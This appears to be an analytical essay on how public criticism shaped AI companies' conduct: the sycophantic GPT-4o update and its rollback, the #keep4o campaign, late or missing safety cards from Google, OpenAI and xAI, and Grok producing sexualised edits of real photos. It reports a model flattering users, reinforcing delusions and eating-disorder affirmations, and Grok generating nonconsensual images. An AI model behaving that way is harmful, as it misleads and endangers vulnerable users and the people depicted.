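The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also found that the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

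Before the release, OpenAI tested the model offline on a fixed set of questions. The results were generally good, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people who had the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Several of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that this one "felt" slightly off. Their concern was mostly about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the trial's good results, and it released the update.

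The trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by users' approval, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. The testers were the only safeguard that didn't depend on that approval.

### Screenshots and a quick reversal

Over the following days, users posted many examples of ChatGPT's praise on social media. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described asking it for comments on an outline and being told that the material was "absolutely pivotal". The journalist admitted to enjoying the praise at first, before wondering whether ChatGPT would ever point out a bad idea.

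In one of the more worrying examples, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg. A single answer like this was enough to show a serious fault, as with Google's "gorilla" label.

Prominent critics included Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive, and Clement Delangue, who ran the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fast Feed's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave. The Model Spec has a section against sycophancy, so critics could hold OpenAI to its own standard.

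By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the old and new versions. The old version included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

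The public complaints very probably caused this rollback, or at least made it much faster. OpenAI said it had relied on internal signals as well as user feedback, and it can catch faults without public complaints. In June 2025, for example, it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. But OpenAI had no comparable test for sycophancy in April, and the users in its trial had approved of the model. Neither OpenAI nor Goldman mentions a regulator or a lawsuit.

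The rollback was also easy, because the earlier version was ready to use and few people could have come to depend on the new one in three days.

### Two explanations

OpenAI first explained itself in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and thanked everyone who had spoken up. The post mentioned the thumbs-up button as a normal part of training but left out the new reward signal, the trial and the testers' doubts. The developer Simon Willison, who had also commented on Recall, called it "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025). *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* was harsher, complaining that OpenAI seemed to have learned little.

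On 2 May OpenAI published the much longer account, which describes the training, the trial and the decision to overrule the testers. Willison was delighted and compared it to a good report on a technical outage. The second post is more credible than the first, partly because it admits that OpenAI's own experts had noticed something wrong, which a company that wanted only to protect its reputation would be unlikely to disclose.

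Criticism may have prompted the second post as well as the rollback. Willison and others had objected to the first post, and the second supplied much of what the first lacked. However, OpenAI may have planned to publish more anyway, since it had said from the start that it was still investigating, and three days is a short time to write such a detailed report from scratch.

Outsiders still could not check the diagnosis in OpenAI's longer post. The company did not publish its test results or how heavily it weighted each reward signal, so nobody else could measure how much the thumbs-up signal had contributed. Twitter, by contrast, had released the code for its cropping software with its study.

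### Which promises can outsiders check?

The two posts contained a long list of promised improvements. Most of them concern decisions inside the company.

| What OpenAI promised | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release | Nothing, because OpenAI decides this privately |
| Give testers' impressions more weight | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Test for sycophancy before each release | Only the results that OpenAI publishes |
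| Let volunteers try some updates first | No mention of this in the release notes up to May 2026 |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Regular announcements, but limitations only in some |
| Offer a choice of default personalities | Users can now choose a style and adjust its warmth |
| Explore ways for the public to influence default behaviour | OpenAI used public input in revising its Model Spec in September 2025 |

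The promise to list known limitations is the easiest to test, and OpenAI has kept it unevenly. In June 2025 the company described faults in a new voice mode, including occasional sounds that resembled advertisements. But its notes on the February, March and May 2026 updates to ChatGPT's everyday models describe only improvements, even though these updates changed tone and style, as the faulty April 2025 update had.

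OpenAI also updated its release notes late for at least one change. On 10 January 2026 it reduced how long some models spent on a problem before answering, and accidentally reduced one other setting. It first mentioned this in the notes on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake.

Tests for sycophancy matter more than release notes, but checking OpenAI's tests depends on what the company chooses to put in its safety documents. Critics of several AI companies have found such documents late or incomplete. Independent researchers can avoid that problem by testing the released models themselves.

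### Did later models flatter less?

The clearest improvement is a drop in open praise. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in long conversations, using another language model to play a user in 14 situations, some of them high-risk. Klem and Peters report that the average intensity of ChatGPT's praise fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5, on a scale that ran up to 3.

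The research assistants' comments suggest that the difference mattered. In one GPT-4o conversation, ChatGPT did not respond to signs that something was wrong until about the fifteenth turn, when it suggested rest and a crisis line. In a GPT-5 conversation, the whole second half consisted of suggestions to seek help.

The GPT-4o in these tests was probably a version from after the rollback, because GPT-5 did not exist until August 2025. If so, the rollback removed the worst flattery but left a good deal behind. The fix was partly superficial because OpenAI returned to a less sycophantic model that had been trained in much the same way.

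Klem and Peters tested four chatbots for a less obvious kind of sycophancy, using stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one test, they used stories in which the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, and checked whether the chatbot reassured the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. In another, they told each story once from each person's side, so a chatbot that found both people blameless had agreed with whoever was asking.

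ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3, gave sycophantic responses 81.6 percent of the time across these measures, more often than Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek did in their public apps. The rate was 63.6 percent when the researchers reached GPT-5.3 through its API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. Most academic studies use the API, so they may underestimate how much sycophancy ordinary ChatGPT users see.

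These figures call for some caution because reassuring someone who has behaved badly can be tactful, and because the researchers used GPT-4o to score the answers in the first test. They also did not test GPT-4o as a chatbot, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.3 was better or worse than that model. Still, the two studies together suggest that newer models give less extravagant praise but tend to take the user's side. Adler had warned in 2025 that a model told not to flatter might learn to avoid flattery only "when it'll be obvious".

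Other companies' models are sycophantic too. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic than older ones. The finding is mildly reassuring, but the April affair does not seem to have started a general decline in sycophancy.

The same study gives some reason to doubt that sycophancy always does much harm. Its 1,500 participants faced choices such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot mostly argued for that inclination, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up making more similar choices than people who decided alone. They apparently learned something useful despite the slant. This is weak evidence about a person in a mental health crisis, who may have no second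 opinion and much more at stake than a few dollars.

Participants also found a more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's trial, in which people had seemed to like the flattering update. Perhaps people enjoyed the praise for a few conversations and then tired of it, or perhaps they want frank advice about investments but encouragement about their own writing.

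### The protest against GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch event, which some users did not find funny.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held a question session on Reddit, which complaints soon dominated. One student said GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and wanted to be able to choose the earlier model again.

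Within days, Altman announced that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could go back to GPT-4o. He conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people (Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). The company soon put the model in the standard menu for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). Free users did not get it back.

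This was a partial rollback, since GPT-5 remained the default. The complaints clearly contributed to it, but OpenAI also had a financial reason to listen. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that customers were leaving. In Hirschman's terms, exit reinforced voice. OpenAI restored the model only for paying users, which fits a financial motive well. Keeping GPT-4o running cost money, though, and Altman said that OpenAI would consider usage when deciding how long to offer it.

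### What the #keep4o movement wanted

Many protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent of the posts described an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a creative partner called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

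Lai also found that 28 percent of posts that mentioned losing the choice between models referred to users' rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The forced switch therefore seems to have given people who had lost different things a common argument about fairness, although a study of posts can't prove that the switch caused the protest.

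Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to the end of March 2026. Slightly under half of the classifiable posts made a specific demand. The table shows the share of those posts that made each of the main demands, and a post could make more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts (%) |
|---|---|
| Explain major changes and take responsibility for them | 46 |
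| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42 |
| Stop altering how the model behaves | 21 |
| Let users choose their own model | 20 |
| Stop describing users as addicted or deluded | 13 |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12 |
| Preserve the model for long-term or independent use | 4 |

The demand to stop altering the model refers partly to a change in September 2025, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever one the user had selected. People who had won GPT-4o back were sometimes switched to another model, often in the conversations they cared about most.

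Both studies describe a small, committed group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, and had so far checked only part of the sorting against a human reader. The percentages are a fair guide to what campaigners wrote about, but not to what ChatGPT users in general wanted.

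### Attachment as a reason to retire the model

Some people thought the protest itself showed what was wrong with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that users' attachment to a model good at emotional attunement was a safety concern because it could lead them to oppose the model's removal. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the model "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon, then deleted the post.

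There was evidence of serious harm to some users, but not of how common it was. Rolling Stone described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, in some cases before the April update. The New York Times published a similar article, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* followed. In late August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Several more families brought similar cases in November.

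The lawsuits came too late to affect OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in early August, but they gave the company a strong reason not to offer the model indefinitely. OpenAI had already described GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, and in October 2025 it revised the Model Spec to discourage behaviour that could isolate people or make them dependent.

Campaigners objected that this treated all of them as patients. Some said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety or depression, and many had simply found it better for writing. These accounts should be taken seriously, but they can't show whether the model was safe. Someone whose false beliefs ChatGPT keeps confirming may also describe it as kind and understanding, so complaints are much less useful for finding faults that people enjoy than faults that annoy them.

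### A louder protest that failed

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and that the August complaints had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and more control over style.

The usage figure may understate demand for GPT-4o, because free users could not choose the model and everyone else had to select it from a menu. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1 percent of that would be half a million people. Still, only a very small share of users chose a model that OpenAI had to maintain and defend in court.

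OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, which was short given that the company had promised plenty. When it announced the retirement of two other models that May, it allowed 30 days for one and 90 for the other. Some business customers kept GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

According to Wu's daily counts, the #keep4o campaign posted more around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 than it had in August 2025, when OpenAI restored the model. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. The campaign's central demand was the same both times, so the number of posts can't explain the different outcomes. Posts on X are an incomplete measure, since they leave out Reddit and cancelled subscriptions, but the contrast is hard to dismiss.

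The campaign had a weaker case in February than in August. In August it could argue that OpenAI had taken a working tool from paying customers overnight and given them an untried replacement. That was a good argument, and OpenAI could easily fix the problem. By February customers had had six months to adjust, the newer models were warmer, and most people had moved to them. The campaign could still argue that nothing else could replace GPT-4o for the people who loved it. This may well have been true, but OpenAI could satisfy them only by keeping the model available for as long as anyone wanted it. Families were also suing OpenAI over the same model, and their claims, unlike the campaign's, could lead to a legal penalty.

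The April critics had a stronger case. Anyone could reproduce their examples, the behaviour broke OpenAI's own published rules, and almost nobody was asking to keep it. OpenAI never brought the flattering update back. But a good argument had not been enough by itself. Expert testers had already raised a vaguer version of it in private, and OpenAI had given more weight to a favourable trial. It acted on the same concern a few days later, when thousands of people could see the evidence and prominent critics were repeating the complaint.

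The campaign has continued on a smaller scale. On 7 October 2026 a supporter proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the plan, which would not require OpenAI to run the model or reveal how it was trained. OpenAI might still refuse, because once people had copied the weights, it could not withdraw them or add safeguards. Developers can still use some versions of GPT-4o through the API, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will end this access in January 2027.

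## Missing safety documents at Google, OpenAI and xAI

ChatGPT users could see that GPT-4o flattered people, but only OpenAI knew which tests it had run before release. AI companies normally report such tests in a model card or system card. In 2025 Google released its best model without a card and published one three weeks later. OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 did not need one, and xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety results. In all three cases critics mainly wanted information, which a company can supply without changing its product.

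### What belongs in a model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that every model come with a short, standardized document so that customers and regulators could compare models. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine parts of the original card: model details, intended use, factors that affect how well the model works, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Developers would report results separately for different groups of people. Such a card for IBM's face analysis software would have given the error rate for darker-skinned women, which Buolamwini and Gebru had to measure themselves.

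A chatbot has far more uses than a program that labels faces, so AI companies have expanded the model card. A system card usually covers a model and the safeguards around it, though companies use the two names loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, describes how the company trained the model, tested its abilities and tried to make it safer. Readers now also expect the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and of tests for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

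A card covers only what the company chose to test and report. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it assesses before a release, so even a complete card published on time might no longer mention it. Still, in 2026 a card revealed a safeguard that Anthropic had hidden from users of Claude Fable 5.

### What the companies had promised

Google and OpenAI were among the companies that made pledges at the White House in July 2023. They agreed to publish a report with each major public model more powerful than any before it. The report would cover safety tests, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023 Google also accepted a voluntary G7 code that included a similar promise.

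At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to report its abilities and limitations publicly, and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in testing. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

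These promises gave critics a published standard to judge the companies by, as OpenAI's Model Spec had in the dispute over flattery. But the promises were voluntary, and no government enforced them. The passages that critics quoted also set no deadline, so a company could publish months late and argue that it had kept its word. That would be a very generous reading of the promise, because a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using the model.

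### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. It said the model beat its rivals on common tests "by meaningful margins", but published no model card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement never mentioned safety. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and check its safety later.

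Google told Fortune on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that Google had already run safety tests but had not published a model card because the release was experimental. Doshi said the card would come with the full launch.

The label was a poor excuse. TIME reported that Google had just offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to reach more people "asap". OpenAI had published a card for GPT-4.5 even though it called that model a "research preview".

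Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and had only a brief section on safety tests. Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), his main complaint was that it lacked important results, such as those of attempts to extract instructions for biological weapons. Bankston suspected that Google either had not finished its tests or was holding back the results until a wider release. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only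 once per model family, because a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that addressed much of this complaint. Google included specific evaluations and concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them, either in the new card or in a longer technical report in late June.

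Google would probably have published all of this eventually. Doshi had described a card as a normal part of a full launch, and Google had announced the report on dangerous capabilities before Bankston complained that such results were missing. The criticism may have led Google to publish a few weeks sooner, since its first card came out while it was still calling the model a preview.

### The lawmakers' letter

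On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it, a number that later rose to 63. They included MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. As individual signatories they had no power to make Google answer, so the letter counts as informal criticism.

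PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories asked the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to state which government agencies and outside testers had taken part in each release, and when.

Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and it told TIME that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, and three private firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. This was more serious than a late document, because the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

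Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. At Seoul, the companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which gave them wide discretion. They also agreed to explain how governments were involved, but in April Google did not answer when Fortune asked directly about the institute. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* draws roughly this distinction, accusing the company of violating the spirit of the testing promise and explicitly violating the promise to explain.

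In response to the letter, Google therefore partly answered one of its three demands five months after the release, and gave that answer to a journalist instead of adding it to the model's documents. The statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) contained no timetable and no new definition of deployment.

The letter had little official pressure behind it. Peter Kyle, the technology minister, had said in 2024 that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation. PauseAI had held a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office, which PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes as the group's biggest yet. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, said the group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby.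 OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for a research tool that February.

A strict demand to publish safety reports on release day could lead a company to rush its tests, or keep safety staff writing a report when they should be fixing a fault. A deadline of a few weeks after release might produce better documents. These are good reasons for a late report, but they don't justify waiting until after public release to give outside testers the model.

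Google has since published model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, the day the company launched the model. The earlier criticism may have helped, but by then new laws had also given Google a reason to publish on time.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". Two days later, it released a safety report with its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which did better than GPT-4.1 on many tests.

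The objections were milder than those to Google. Manton Reece (2025), a software developer and OpenAI customer, did not want to overreact but found the omission "a little concerning". He thought system cards were worth having even if they gave an imperfect picture. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though below the level at which the company would have refused to release it. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

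OpenAI's reason had some merit, because running a full set of tests on every minor model would take time away from testing the most powerful ones. But a less powerful model can still be less safe in some respect, such as being more willing to help with a harmful request. Ten days later OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which showed how much a supposedly small change could matter.

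OpenAI published some safety results a month after releasing GPT-4.1. When it added the model to ChatGPT on 14 May, it used the release notes to direct readers to a new Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of scores from standard tests that measure, for example, how well models refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to get round their safeguards. The hub lacked the fuller discussion of dangerous abilities found in a normal system card. Complaints about GPT-4.1 may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the scores, but by then the dispute over flattery had drawn far more attention to its testing.

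Later in 2025, OpenAI published a system card addendum for GPT-5.1, even though the model was only an update to GPT-5. In it, OpenAI reported safety measurements for the new versions and said that its standard tests now covered emotional reliance on ChatGPT and signs of delusion or mania. A short addendum like this would have answered most of the objections to GPT-4.1 with less work than a full report.

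### Grok 4 and its rivals' researchers

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. People already had reason to ask how xAI tested its models, because an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" that week. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and a break from the practice of other major laboratories (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak of OpenAI had hesitated to comment on a competitor, but wrote that "it's not about competition" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*).

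xAI gave no reason for the omission and did not tell Fortune whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, denied that it had done no testing. He said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Marks wanted to know which tests the company had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Hendrycks's answer settled none of this.

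xAI was more open about a fault that users could see. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI explained that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what Musk or the company had said. The company changed the model's instructions and posted the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders could then see what had changed, but they could not tell from the instructions how the model would behave in untested situations.

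xAI seems to have eventually published a safety report for Grok 4. The model card is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the release, and covers harmful requests, deception and knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. TIME wrote nine days later that xAI had still released no report, so the card evidently attracted little notice. The researchers' criticism may have prompted the card, but xAI never said so.

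Marks and Barak worked for companies that could gain customers if people distrusted Grok. This hardly affects their central claim, since anyone could check in July whether xAI had published a safety report. They also knew what such reports should contain because their employers wrote them. Like the researchers at Amazon's competitors who had signed the letter about Rekognition, they had expertise and a conflict of interest.

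Rivalry is a better reason to doubt the comparison with other laboratories, because that comparison made them look more consistent than they were. Google had been three weeks late with a safety document that spring, and Barak's own employer, OpenAI, had never published a full card for GPT-4.1. Researchers may also find it easier to criticize a competitor in public than their own company. If so, the public will hear about some missing documents and not others, even when every complaint is accurate.

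### Measuring disclosure across the industry

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on the same 100 indicators, such as whether a company reports its risk tests when it releases a model. The index therefore depends less on which releases attract critics. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), assessed 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41.

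The fall in scores exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also added companies, including xAI, which tied for the lowest score, 14. But there is other evidence of a retreat. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

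The table shows the percentage of indicators that each company satisfied in three areas closely related to the disputes.

| Area | Google, Gemini 2.5 | OpenAI, o3 | xAI, Grok 3 | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 20 | 60 | 0 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 40 | 80 | 0 | 37 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 | 71 | 0 | 43 |

The figures do not cover GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, and a company gets credit for disclosing a test even if the test was poor. But the findings about Google support Bankston and PauseAI, who had made much the same complaints. Wan and colleagues counted four companies that had tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and Google was not one of them. They also found that Google had not disclosed which outside parties it hired to evaluate risk.

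Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, so most of them could evidently report tests on time when they wanted to. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could encourage lawsuits. IBM scored 95 overall, which suggests secrecy is largely a choice, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and its model was much smaller than Google's or OpenAI's.

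The index also prompts some disclosure. The researchers sent every company its provisional scores and invited corrections, much as Buolamwini had sent companies her results before publication. The replies raised the average score by nearly 10 points. Part of the increase came from clarifications, but several companies also released new information, for example about how they protect their models from theft. Companies seem to find it easier to act on a list of precise questions than on a general accusation of secrecy.

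### From promise to legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes the act's text, in which lawmakers wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but "not all developers" reported enough to protect the public. They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

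Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, Google could not easily have relied on the word "experimental". The law treats a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, which would be hard to argue for a product offered to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a GPT-4.1 system card would also have failed, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the company has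 a stronger model. But outsiders may be unable to tell which models exceed that threshold, and OpenAI scored zero in the index for disclosure about computing.

The law is also narrower than the original idea of a model card. It focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A company could comply without reporting how often its model flatters users or makes mistakes about particular groups.

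The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the requirement began, including all three in these disputes. Most of the documentation goes to regulators and to businesses that build on the models. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way to comply, also involves detailed safety reports to the Commission's AI Office, but it requires public summaries only in some circumstances. Regulators may therefore learn much more than a critic such as Bankston could.

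Public criticism played at most a modest part in these laws. The EU adopted its act in 2024, before any of the three releases. California's lawmakers cited the uneven voluntary reporting that critics had complained about, but they did not single out any company and would probably have acted without the disputes of 2025.

Both sets of rules leave disputes for critics to pursue. Companies often use new models internally, including for AI research, before releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes what they should report about this use, but acknowledges that developers could treat any such list as the most they need to disclose. Companies can also revise a safety framework without announcing it, which *Silent Revision* (2026) set out to measure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify important changes within 30 days,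 but someone still has to notice when a developer fails to do so.

In July 2026, Hassabis asked for stronger oversight than the lawmakers had requested in their letter. He called for a US watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The lawmakers had asked Google only to say when it would publish its reports and who had tested its models.

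## Altered pictures of real people: xAI's Grok and Meta's Muse Image

In January 2026, xAI faced complaints because people on X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. Anyone could see this harm, whereas the critics of missing safety reports had worried mostly about harm that might happen. xAI restricted Grok in stages between January and March, while governments investigated and blocked it. In July, Meta faced complaints about a less harmful tool that let people generate images from strangers' public Instagram photos, and it withdrew the function after three days.

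### Warnings in 2025

xAI, which had published its safety report on Grok 4 six weeks late, owns X, formerly Twitter, as well as Grok. The chatbot has its own account there. In 2025 anyone could reply to a photo and tell Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would remove women's clothes on request, usually replacing them with a bikini or lingerie. xAI became more permissive that August, when it added a "Spicy Mode" to the separate Grok website, which let people make adult images, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

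X had also paid little attention to this danger in the yearly risk assessments that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

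Private complaints to X about sexual images often failed too. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a 2024 audit in which researchers reported such images to X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images they reported as nonconsensual, but it acted quickly on those they reported as copyright violations. Copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to answer such claims, so X may have been responding to the complaints that could cost it money.

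### How many images?

On 29 December X gave users a new feature for altering real photos. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs X and xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

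Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives an estimate from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, and Conger and colleagues made one for The New York Times. The third came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that used a random sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

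| Researchers | Dates of images | Images examined | What they counted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing, such as bikinis | 53 |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65 |

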